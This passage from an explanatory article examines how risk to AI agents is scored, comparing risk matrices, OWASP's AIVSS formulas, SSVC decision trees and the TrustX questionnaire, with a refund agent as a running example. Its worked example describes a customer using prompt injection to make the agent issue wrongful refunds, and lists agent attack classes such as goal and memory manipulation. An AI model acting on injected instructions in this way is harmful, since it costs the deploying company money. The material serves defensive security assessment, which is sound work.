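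If the score is the maximum rating, low ratings cannot offset a high one. A 3 is treated as equally serious on every dimension, and further 3s add nothing, so an agent rated 3, 3 and 3 scores no worse than P. If the score is a product, each factor scales the others. That is right for a probability and a loss in dollars, but less obviously right for permissions and exposure to attackers, because an agent that no outsider can reach may still delete the wrong records by mistake.

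Some methods let high scores offset low ones, within limits. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives an agent a trust score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, by taking a weighted sum of ten component scores. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30. If the weights were equal, an agent that scored 95 on everything except security would get a total of 88.5 with a security score of 30, but only 30 with a security score of 29.9. The cap prevents good planning from making up for terrible security, but makes the total very sensitive to small measurement errors near the threshold.

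A geometric mean is less abrupt. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which scores AI models rather than agents, uses one to combine a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*. The formula is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where the user sets the weight *w*. If *s* is 90, *c* is 70 and *w* is 0.5, the result is about 52, whereas the ordinary average of 90 and 30 (100 − *c*) is 60. A low value pulls the result down further than it would in an ordinary average, but a high value still raises it.

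Ratings can also overlap. The copy's permission to delete order records might raise its ratings for permissions, reversibility and blast radius. A sum would count that fact three times, while a maximum would count it once. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that strongly correlated factors add little information beyond what one of them provides.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

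A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, combines the two ratings into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10 per cent. Such matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

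Krisper retells an example in which Cox applied a US military risk matrix to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but a 10-pound spill is more severe than a one-ounce spill, so the matrix rates the weekly leak high and the constant leak medium.

Cox's most worrying result is that following a risk matrix can be worse than picking hazards at random when severity falls as frequency rises. For example, a two-by-two matrix might measure frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and split each axis at 0.5. It rates a hazard as low risk if both values are low, and as medium risk if only one is high. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so it is rated medium, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.065. A hazard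 with a severity of 0.3 has a frequency of 0.45, so it is rated low, but its risk is 0.135. Every medium hazard on this line has a risk below 0.125 and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125, so the matrix ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

This pattern may well be common among agents, because companies create it on purpose. The refund agent often makes small refunds without approval, while larger ones are rarer and go to a person for approval. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) similarly point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk management in general reduces how often the most serious hazards occur.

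Cox also worked out what a sound matrix would look like, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge, because a line of equal risk slopes downward across any edge, leaving some points on the green side with more risk than some on the red side. Two further conditions leave only one possible colouring for a three-by-three grid: green along the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow in the other three cells. A catastrophe in the lowest likelihood class is then always green. A security team would probably reject such a grid for an agent that could delete the company's database.

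### In defence of rough scales

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox described, but the matrix still ranked the actual infections correctly, with the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers got a reversal only after adding invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. However, the matrix was so coarse that risks differing by a factor of a thousand shared the low category. The researchers concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

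Others defend matrices as a way to sort risks and start a discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a coarse tool that can show large differences in risk but not fine detail. Talbot argues that a risk in the top ten needs attention whether it is third or fourth, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later reply, *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023), Talbot adds that hardly anyone uses two-by-two grids, that critics tend to pick badly designed examples, and that competent assessors also use other evidence. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

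The defence is stronger when a person looks at the grid and can overrule it than when software uses the result to approve an agent automatically. Even experienced users can misjudge the arithmetic. In 2017, Talbot wrote that adding likelihood and consequence would give the same priorities as multiplying them. But a risk rated 5 and 1 ranks above one rated 2 and 3 when the ratings are added (6 to 5) and below it when they are multiplied (5 to 6). By 2023, Talbot was warning that multiplying the ratings sets a matrix up to fail.

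### Thresholds, gaps and checking the result

A threshold is useful only if crossing it triggers an action. For excessive permissions, a rating of 3 could mean that the agent can't launch until someone removes the unneeded permissions or a named manager accepts them in writing. The skills benchmark instead attaches a label, "malicious", to any skill that scores 7 or more. That label implies intent, but a careless author could write a skill with the same ratings.

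The right response also depends on how much money or effort it would take. Talbot's example is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, which is a low risk but worth fixing because a plumber is cheap. Similarly, removing a spare permission may often take just a few minutes, so a company could reasonably do it even for agents far below the threshold.

Assessors will sometimes lack information, for example because nobody has a full list of what a service account can do. Suppose a score is the average of four ratings, controls are required from 2.5, and an agent has ratings of 3, 3 and 2 and one unknown. The average is 2.67 if the assessor leaves out the unknown, 2.75 if it counts as a 3, and 2.25 if it counts as a 1, in which case the controls are not required. Treating unknowns as the worst case gives teams a reason to find the missing information, but it will also flag some harmless agents. *AgentAudit*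 reports a confidence value with each component score, so readers can see which scores are uncertain.

An agent should be re-scored when its job changes, as well as when the agent itself changes. If the company moves its customer emails to another system, the refund agent no longer needs its permission to send email, even though nobody has changed its account.

The last part is calibration. Wallach and colleagues list predictive validity among the kinds of evidence that a measurement is sound, which here would mean that agents with higher ratings later have more incidents. Testing this takes a lot of data. Suppose a company has 20 agents with a permissions rating of 3 and 20 with a rating of 1, and over a year four agents in the first group and one in the second have an incident. If the rating made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about a third of the time. Some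 researchers try to avoid the problem by estimating probabilities and losses directly, as Krisper recommends, but those estimates also need checking.

### An attempt to replace judgement with observable factors

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), focuses on indicators and rating rules. Murphy and Matthews want to reduce guesswork in five-point ratings of likelihood and impact, which they expect to be too low because people are optimistic and teams want to launch. One of their motives is a US executive order against ideological bias in AI, but that order concerns model outputs, so it is only loosely related to risk assessment.

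They propose 64 observable factors in seven categories. Assessors rate the likelihood of a bias incident by checking whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new, and how often such incidents have happened before, rather than by guessing. A rating starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each factor that applies. For the exposure of sensitive data, a system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable has three impact factors, so its impact rating is at least 4. The risk score is likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5), with all three rated from 1 to 5.

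Assessors still need judgement to score the copy of the refund agent, which can export the customer list. If they decide that the list covers many people and is very valuable but not very sensitive, the impact is 3, but it rises to 4 if they consider home addresses very sensitive. They may still disagree, but about how sensitive home addresses are, which is easier to discuss than a general impression. The rule also gives every factor the same weight, and it can make an agent that has never run look safe because it has no history of incidents.

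The formula gives odd results at both ends of the control scale. The weakest controls, rated 1, still reduce the risk by a fifth, so the highest possible score is 20 instead of 25. Controls rated 5 reduce any risk to zero. Murphy and Matthews accept that some factors will overlap and argue that this matters little in additive scoring. But they add factors only within each rating, and then multiply the ratings. If one fact raises both likelihood and impact from 3 to 4, their product rises from 9 to 16.

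The score can also depend on whether a factor counts towards impact or likelihood. Murphy and Matthews count a system's autonomy towards impact, while IMDA counts it towards likelihood. Suppose the other factors give an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, and autonomy adds one point. The product of impact and likelihood is then 8 if the point goes to impact and 9 if it goes to likelihood.

Murphy and Matthews present the counting rule as a guideline and expect assessors to rely mostly on expert judgement, so two assessors with the same facts could still give different scores. They did not test the framework, and they base their claim that the factors reduce bias and improve consistency on earlier research about breaking hard judgements into smaller ones. They say that organisations still need to try the framework in practice. A first test would need fairly few resources. Two groups of assessors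 could rate the same ten agents, one group with the list of factors and one without, and researchers could compare how much the ratings vary within each group.

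## How does OWASP's system score a vulnerability in an agent?

AIVSS fixes the factors, the rule for rating each one, the formula and the severity bands, so it leaves assessors less freedom than Murphy and Matthews do. An assessor starts with the CVSS score a flaw would get in ordinary software and raises it according to how much the agent can do.

The method is still changing. The project presented a draft in late 2025, and *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), a blog post about that draft, gave 2026 as the expected release year for version 1.0. In *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March, and that is still the version on the project's website. OWASP released it with a mapping to AIUC-1, a standard for agents.

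### The CVSS score underneath

CVSS describes a flaw with eleven base metrics. Five cover how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex it is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person has to take part. Three more rate the harm to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last three rate the same kinds of harm to other systems.

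The calculator scores the combination of these ratings rather than adding them up. As OWASP explained in the July 2025 version of AIVSS, experts sorted the possible combinations into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. The calculator looks up the group's score, then subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in that group. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. AIVSS uses the same bands.

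AIVSS accepts only scores from version 4.0 of CVSS. That version rates harm to other systems separately, which is useful for agents because a compromised agent can often reach several systems. But *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that version 3 was still the most widely used, so many companies would have to rate their known flaws again under version 4.0.

Suppose a customer can use prompt injection to make the refund agent refund an order that arrived safely. The attack works over the internet, is simple, and needs no special conditions or help from anyone else. The attacker needs an ordinary customer account with an order on it, which counts as low privileges. The harm is a low loss of integrity, since some refund records are now wrong. These ratings give a CVSS score of 5.3, or Medium. If the attacker didn't need an account, the score would be 6.9.

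### Ten factors and two formulas

The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors. A rating of 0 means the agent lacks the trait, 0.5 means it has the trait in a limited form, and 1 means it has the trait in full.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | The refund agent | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without a person's approval | Pays refunds up to $200 alone | 1 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | Narrow tools for refunds and email | 0.5 |
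| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive tool use | Customer messages lead to refunds | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | Uses messages and order records | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | Varies within a fixed limit | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Partial logs | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | Memory within a session | 0.5 |
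| Identity | Takes on different roles as it runs | One fixed service account | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | Works with none | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | Cannot change its configuration | 0 |

The sum is 4.5 out of 10. Two formulas turn it into a score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

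AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS stands for "Agentic AI Risk Score", although in version 0.8 it is only the number of points that the agent's traits add to the CVSS score. (In the July version, the same abbreviation meant the factor sum itself, so AARS values from the two versions aren't comparable.)

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP sets the default close to 1, at 0.97, because a prompt injection is often just text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use their own agents to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

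The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Controls count as strong only if someone has validated them and they work consistently in real operation. Otherwise the assessor should assume 1.00.

For the refund agent, the gap between 5.3 and 10 is 4.7. Multiplying 4.7 by 0.45 and 0.97 gives an AARS of about 2.05. Adding that to 5.3 gives 7.35, which rounds to 7.4.

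| Refund agent | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Attack demonstrated, no mitigation | 7.4 | High |
| Attack in active use | 7.4 | High |
| No known exploit | 6.4 | Medium |
| Partial mitigation | 6.1 | Medium |
| Strong mitigation | 4.9 | Medium |
| Factor sum of 3.5 instead of 4.5 | 6.9 | Medium |

The last three rows all use the default multiplier of 0.97. Multipliers of 0.97 and 1.00 give the same result after rounding, so the score doesn't change when attackers start using the flaw. In practice, the threat multiplier mostly separates flaws with a known exploit from flaws without one.

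The amount of money at risk affects the score only indirectly. If a manager raised the refund limit to $2,000, the score would stay at 7.4 unless the assessor decided that the loss of integrity was now high or that the refund tool no longer counted as narrow.

### Why the scores bunch together near the top

The formula is easier to understand in another form. Let *k* be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation,

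AIVSS = CVSS × (1 − *k*) + 10 × *k*

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. For the refund agent, *k* is about 0.44, so every flaw's score moves 44 per cent of the way from its CVSS score to 10. Two flaws with CVSS scores of 2.0 and 8.0 would get 5.5 and 8.9, which shrinks the gap from 6 points to 3.4. In an agent with a factor sum of 9, they would get 9.0 and 9.7, so both would be Critical, although the first is trivial by ordinary standards. Taken literally, the formula would give 4.4 to a harmless flaw in the refund agent with a CVSS score of 0.

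OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. In its example, a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. However, the formula can add the most points to the mildest flaws. A flaw that starts at 9.4 can gain at most 0.6 points, while one that starts at 2.1 can gain up to 7.9. This is partly unavoidable on a scale that stops at 10, but it means the formula doesn't quite act as the multiplier OWASP describes.

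The ten worked examples in version 0.8 show the effect. The July 2025 version scored very similar scenarios with a simpler formula, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum and multiplied the result by 0.97.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum, v0.8 | Score, v0.8 | Factor sum, July 2025 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
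| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
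| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

(The July version had a CVSS score of 8.3 for the orchestration example. The others are the same in both versions.)

CVSS puts three of these ten flaws in the Critical band, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. Version 0.8 puts seven in Critical and three in High. The July version put none in Critical, four in High, five in Medium and one in Low. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate the most serious risks to agents, so the flaws a company finds in its own agents would probably score lower.

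The new formula fixes a fault in the July version, which averaged the CVSS score with a score for the agent's traits. In that version, a compromised software library that gave an attacker complete control of the host scored only 5.0, because the agent's traits had little to do with the attack and so lowered the average. In version 0.8, the agent's traits can only add to the CVSS score.

The formula explains only part of the change, though. If OWASP had kept its July ratings for goal manipulation, the new formula would have raised the score from 3.0 to 5.2. The rest of the rise to 7.1 comes from new ratings. Opacity, memory and self-modification each went from 0 to 1 for nearly the same scenario. For the compromised library, OWASP rated the same attack twice within a year, and the factor sum went from 1.0 to 6.5. The list of factors changed slightly between versions (language replaced planning),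 but that can't account for such a large difference.

Anyone who compares published AIVSS scores needs to know which version produced them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVSS to rate 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The study is from August 2026 but uses version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum. In one threat, an attacker reuses a payment authorisation that a customer has already signed. This threat has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4, and version 0.5 scores it 6.3, or Medium. The version 0.8 formula gives 9.3, or Critical, from the same two numbers. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in any of the set-ups studied, and this one was not among them.

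It isn't clear which version is closer to the truth. CVSS may well underrate attacks on systems built around language models. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated a set of such threats with CVSS 3.1 and with an older OWASP method that also considers the attacker's motive. Six threats were critical under the OWASP method and none were under CVSS. This shows only that the two methods disagree, and choosing between them would take data on how much harm the threats cause.

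### The agent's traits or the attack's?

Under the rating rules, the ten factors are traits of the agent. An assessor rates persistence by how much the agent remembers, and tools by what it can reach. On this reading, an agent has one factor sum, and every flaw in it gets the same *k*. The checklist in the July version explicitly required assessors to calculate one value for the agent and reuse it for each kind of flaw.

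In both versions, the worked examples take a different approach and rate a factor by how much it matters to the attack. In the goal manipulation example, tools get a 0 because no tool access is "relevant to this low-impact information provision scenario". In the library example, language gets a 0 because the attack works through code. Some ratings aren't about the agent at all. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and opacity gets a 1 because the deception is designed to escape notice. In the untraceability example, persistence gets a 0.5 because the gaps in the logs last until someone fixes the defect, which has nothing to do with the agent's memory.

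Version 0.8 calls AARS a "Vulnerability-Specific Score", so the project may intend the second reading. This makes some sense, because long-term memory adds nothing to an attack that doesn't use it. But the rating rules would then need rewording, because an assessor who follows them as written will get different numbers from one who copies the examples.

The difference can change the refund agent's severity rating. Its factor sum of 4.5 comes from the rules as written. Working from the same facts, an assessor who follows the examples might rate session memory 0 because the injection works in a single message, and rate the partial logs 0 because they don't help the attacker get the refund. The factor sum would then be 3.5 and the score 6.9, making the flaw Medium instead of High.

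Aviv and colleagues documented the interpretation they chose, which gives a factor a 0 if it doesn't apply to the attack path. They count non-determinism only if a decision by the language model helps the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, configuration or policy while it runs.

The CVSS scores in the examples have a similar problem. In the goal manipulation example, the CVSS score is only 2.1, partly because OWASP rates the attack as needing active user interaction, on the grounds that the attacker has to converse with the assistant. But the CVSS specification counts only actions by someone other than the attacker as user interaction. If nobody else is involved, the flaw's CVSS score is Medium to begin with, and the agent's traits account for less of the result, although version 0.8 treats the agent's situation as the main source of risk.

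### How much credit do controls get?

Suppose the company decides that a person must approve every refund. If the reviewers are careful, this would stop most wrongful refunds. The assessor can record the change in two places:

- As a trait of the agent, it lowers autonomy from 1 to 0 and the score from 7.4 to 6.9.
- As a strong mitigation, it lowers the score from 7.4 to 4.9.

If the assessor records it in both places, the score is 4.6. The document has no rule against this. The $200 limit raises the same issue, because it already helps keep the tools rating at 0.5 and the integrity loss low. Counting it again as a partial mitigation would lower the score to 6.1.

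The formula supports OWASP's advice to limit an agent's powers before fixing a mild flaw. In the goal manipulation example, each one-point reduction in the factor sum lowers the score by about 0.8. But for severe flaws, restricting the agent barely changes the score. If a person had to approve everything the agent did in the tool misuse example, its autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, and the score would still be 9.9.

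The mitigation factor, by contrast, can reduce a score too much. Strong mitigation lowers even a 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong controls can be rated High or Critical. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical. An agent that controls a city's water supply would be rated Medium at worst once its controls passed validation, no matter how much harm would result if they failed.

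OWASP also calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but with strong mitigation, seven of the ten examples score below it. So does the refund agent, at 4.9 against 5.3. These lower scores may be reasonable, since a CVSS base score doesn't account for a company's own controls. But they conflict with OWASP's reason for setting the lowest mitigation factor at 0.67, which is that no control can fully remove the risk an agent's traits add. For the refund agent, those traits add about 2.1 points and strong mitigation removes 2.4. If OWASP applied the factor only to the added points, the refund agent would score 6.7 and no score could fall below its CVSS value. Strong controls would then lower scores much less, perhaps too little.

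OWASP treats 0.67 as provisional and has already changed the threat multiplier. For a flaw with no known exploit, the multiplier was 0.91 in the July version and is now 0.50. It used to apply to the whole score, but now applies only to the points that the agent's traits add.

### What the bands can and cannot do

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It rules out averaging them and tells assessors to treat flaws in the same band as equally urgent. For example, 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical, and the difference between them is meaningless. OWASP says the decimals reflect only the precision of the calculation.

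This warning is more candid than is usual for a scoring system, but it fits badly with the formula. The ten factor ratings are also ordinal, yet the formula adds them as if the step from no memory to session memory were equal to the step from a fixed identity to a limited choice of roles. The warning about averaging final scores applies equally to adding these ratings.

The rule about bands also makes the bunching a bigger problem. Seven of the ten examples are Critical, so a security team that follows the rule would have to treat all seven as equally urgent. CVSS alone would have rated three of them Critical, three High and one Medium. The amplified score is supposed to help the team decide what to fix first, but here it is less useful for that than CVSS alone.

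OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High. It took the boundaries between bands from CVSS for consistency, but warns that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS scores. Nobody has shown that harm increases at 7.0 on the AIVSS scale. The refund agent's scores of 6.9 and 7.4 fall on either side of that boundary because of two ratings that reasonable people could dispute.

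People may still agree on the band more often than this suggests. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people from universities and industry to rate 25 of their threats. All eight rated five of the threats, and each rated ten of the other twenty, giving 120 sets of ratings. After practising on two examples, they filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors without seeing a score or choosing a band, and the researchers calculated the scores afterwards. Two people's ratings of the same threat produced the same band 92.3 per cent of the time. The band also matched the one from the original assessor's ratings in 111 of the 120 cases.

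This is the best evidence so far that different people can use AIVSS consistently, but some uncertainty remains. If most threats belong in one band, raters will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters also had the researchers' tighter rules for the factors, which a company that downloads the OWASP document wouldn't have.

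The result applies to the old formula. Under that formula, which takes an average, changing one factor by half a point moves any score by 0.24. Under version 0.8, the same change moves the score by only 0.05 for a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0, but by 0.38 for one with a CVSS score of 2.1. Assessors using the new version should therefore agree more easily about severe flaws and less easily about mild ones, where AIVSS adds the most to CVSS.

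### Reaching a decision without a number

OWASP is working on a second method that avoids most of this arithmetic. It is based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree. The user answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a score.

CISA, the US cyber security agency, publishes a widely used SSVC tree for ordinary software. Its branches depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether the attacker would gain partial or total control, and how much the organisation's mission and the public's well-being would suffer. The last factor is rated using a small table, which *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reproduces. For example, the impact is medium if the system only supports the mission and the effect on the public is minimal. It is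 high if the system is essential or the harm to the public is irreversible.

For the refund agent, a working demonstration of the attack exists, a script could send the messages, and the attacker would get only partial control. Refunds support the company's mission but aren't essential to it, and the public would barely notice, so the impact is medium. In CISA's tree, these answers lead to "track", which means the company can fix the flaw on its normal schedule. If attackers started using the flaw, the action would change to "attend", which means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors, but the AIVSS score would stay at 7.4.

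The tree doesn't treat ordinal answers as quantities, so nobody has to decide whether session memory should count half as much as long-term memory. It still contains value judgements, because someone had to choose an action for each of the 36 possible combinations of answers to CISA's questions. But a company that disagrees with one of those choices can see and change it more easily than it could a constant such as 0.67.

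Unlike a score, a tree can't rank forty flaws that all lead to "track". Each organisation can also adapt the tree, so the same flaw may lead to different actions at two companies, which makes them hard to compare. CISA's tree has no questions about autonomy, memory or tools, so it would treat the refund agent much like any other payment software. OWASP's version for agents is still a draft. The project wants companies to use it with the AIVSS bands, so that the tree turns a band into a decision that suits the company. If the band is one of the tree's inputs, scoring a flaw 7.4 instead of 6.9 could still change what the company does.

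## How do questionnaires sort a whole agent into a risk tier?

AIVSS can score an agent's flaws only after someone has identified them. A company deciding whether to launch an agent may want to know earlier how risky the whole agent is. Several methods use a questionnaire in which an assessor rates what the agent can do on a few short scales, then combine the ratings with a fixed rule. TrustX takes the highest rating, a score proposed for finance takes an average, and a method from the Cloud Security Alliance multiplies them.

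### Twelve ratings and an autonomy level

The table shows what earns the top rating on each of TrustX's twelve dimensions, and one way to rate the refund agent.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | The refund agent | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | Acts alone up to $200 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | Decides one refund at a time | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | Handles each case separately | 1 |
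| Action authority | Full transaction execution authority | Pays refunds up to $200 | 2 or 3 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | Uses several internal systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | Could harm customers and the refund budget | 2 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | Memory within a session | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | Can't recall emails, but staff may recover some refunds | 2 |
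| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | Works with no other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | Reads order records | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions | Keeps nothing between sessions | 1 |
| Data egress | Multi-tool or external paths | Has two controlled outputs | 2 |

The 2 for autonomy assumes that staff can watch the agent and step in. If nobody does, it should be a 3.

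The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines these levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates them with an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | TrustX tier for this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports | Low |
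| 2 | Collaborator | They divide up the tasks, and the user can take over at any time | Low |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for feedback | Medium |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when a specified risk needs approval | Medium |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch | High |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer could build all five versions with the same model and tools.

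The refund agent's level depends on whose role the assessor considers. It looks like level 4 based on the role of staff, who approve only the refunds above $200. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, who approves nothing. An assessor who considered only the customer's role might choose level 5, which would make the agent High whatever its other ratings.

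TrustX also includes two checklists that don't affect the tier. One checks for six properties, such as a goal and a stopping condition, to decide whether the system counts as an agent. The other records factors, such as personal data and payments, that influence the recommended controls.

### The highest rating decides the tier

Liu and colleagues give these rules:

- An agent is High if any dimension has a 3 or if its autonomy level is 5.
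- It is Medium if its highest rating is a 2, or if its average rating is at least 1.5.
- It is Low if every rating is a 1 and the average is below 1.5.

An assessor could skip the average, which is meant to separate Medium from Low, and get the same tier every time. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one rating is a 2 or a 3, and any such rating already rules out Low.

A separate rule raises agents at autonomy levels 3 and 4 to Medium if their scores are borderline between Low and Medium. Liu and colleagues don't define "borderline". An agent with a single 2 is already Medium, so the rule can only change the tier of an agent that scores 1 on all twelve dimensions. But a 1 for autonomy means a person has to be involved in every action, which hardly fits level 3 or 4, so the rule would mostly catch inconsistent answers.

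Very few agents can be rated Low under these rules. An assistant that remembers the current conversation gets a 2 for persistence, so it is at least Medium even if it only answers questions about public documents.

High is much easier to reach, because a single 3 is enough. If each dimension had an independent 10 per cent chance of a 3, about 72 per cent of agents would be High with twelve dimensions (1 − 0.9^12), compared with 34 per cent with four. Adding dimensions therefore puts more agents in the top tier, even if the agents are no more dangerous. To keep High to a third of agents with twelve dimensions, the chance of a 3 on each would have to fall to about 3.3 per cent.

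Real ratings are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that acts without oversight probably has other powers too. This makes the share of High agents smaller, because the 3s fall on fewer agents. The pattern appears in Liu and colleagues' own illustration, which rated a typical agent of each of seven types. Of the 84 ratings, 11 were 3s, or 13 per cent. Four of the seven agents (57 per cent) were High, compared with the 81 per cent or so expected if the 3s had been independent.

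| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Number of 3s | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 4 | 2.33 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2 | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a robot | 5 | 4 | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1 | 1.42 | High |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 1 | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |

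None of the seven agents is rated Low, not even the autocomplete tool, which only suggests code for a programmer to accept. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues expect such tools to be Low, but this one doesn't qualify because it retains information from the session and can access confidential code.

The transaction agent's score is more worrying, because it puts a system that spends a company's money in a lower tier than one that advises a doctor. Liu and colleagues describe the agent as executing purchases and payments, but they give it a 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would fit the rubric's wording better and would put the agent in the High tier.

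### Why not average?

Liu and colleagues argue that a serious risk in one area should count in full, however safe the agent is otherwise. In their example, a simple average would give the decision support system a low score and hide the risk of its reading regulated data, such as medical records.

They anticipate the objection that this is too strict, and cite the NHS, which adopted ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features and now benefits from it. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products that ignore governance won't survive once the rules become binding.

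The reply is a good reason to flag the risky property, but a weaker reason to put the whole agent in the top tier, because the tier also determines the controls. For High agents, Liu and colleagues list third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and say that the board may have to approve the launch. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background without supervision. This agent has a lot of autonomy but can do very little, and TrustX would still put it in the High tier with surgical robots.

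*CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous systems in healthcare, also doesn't let a strength make up for a weakness. A robot that navigates superbly can't be certified to move patients if it is poor at detecting falls. But *CRAB-H* compares each capability with what the task requires, so the same robot could presumably still qualify for a task in which falls don't matter. In TrustX, a 3 has the same effect whatever the agent is for.

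### What the $200 limit does to the refund agent's tier

The refund agent's tier depends first on its action authority. It can complete a payment without anyone's approval, so an assessor could reasonably decide that it has full transaction execution authority and give it a 3, which makes the agent High. Another assessor could argue that an agent with a $200 limit doesn't have full authority and give it a 2, which would make the agent Medium, with an average of 1.67. The rubric doesn't settle the question, because it describes a 2 as the power to create or modify content, which doesn't describe paying refunds well.

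Even with the limit, the agent is Medium only if the assessor takes the milder reading on three other points. An email to a customer could count as an external path for data. Customers use the agent directly, so its blast radius could count as public-facing. Order records contain names and addresses, which privacy law may regulate. Any one of these stricter readings would add a 3.

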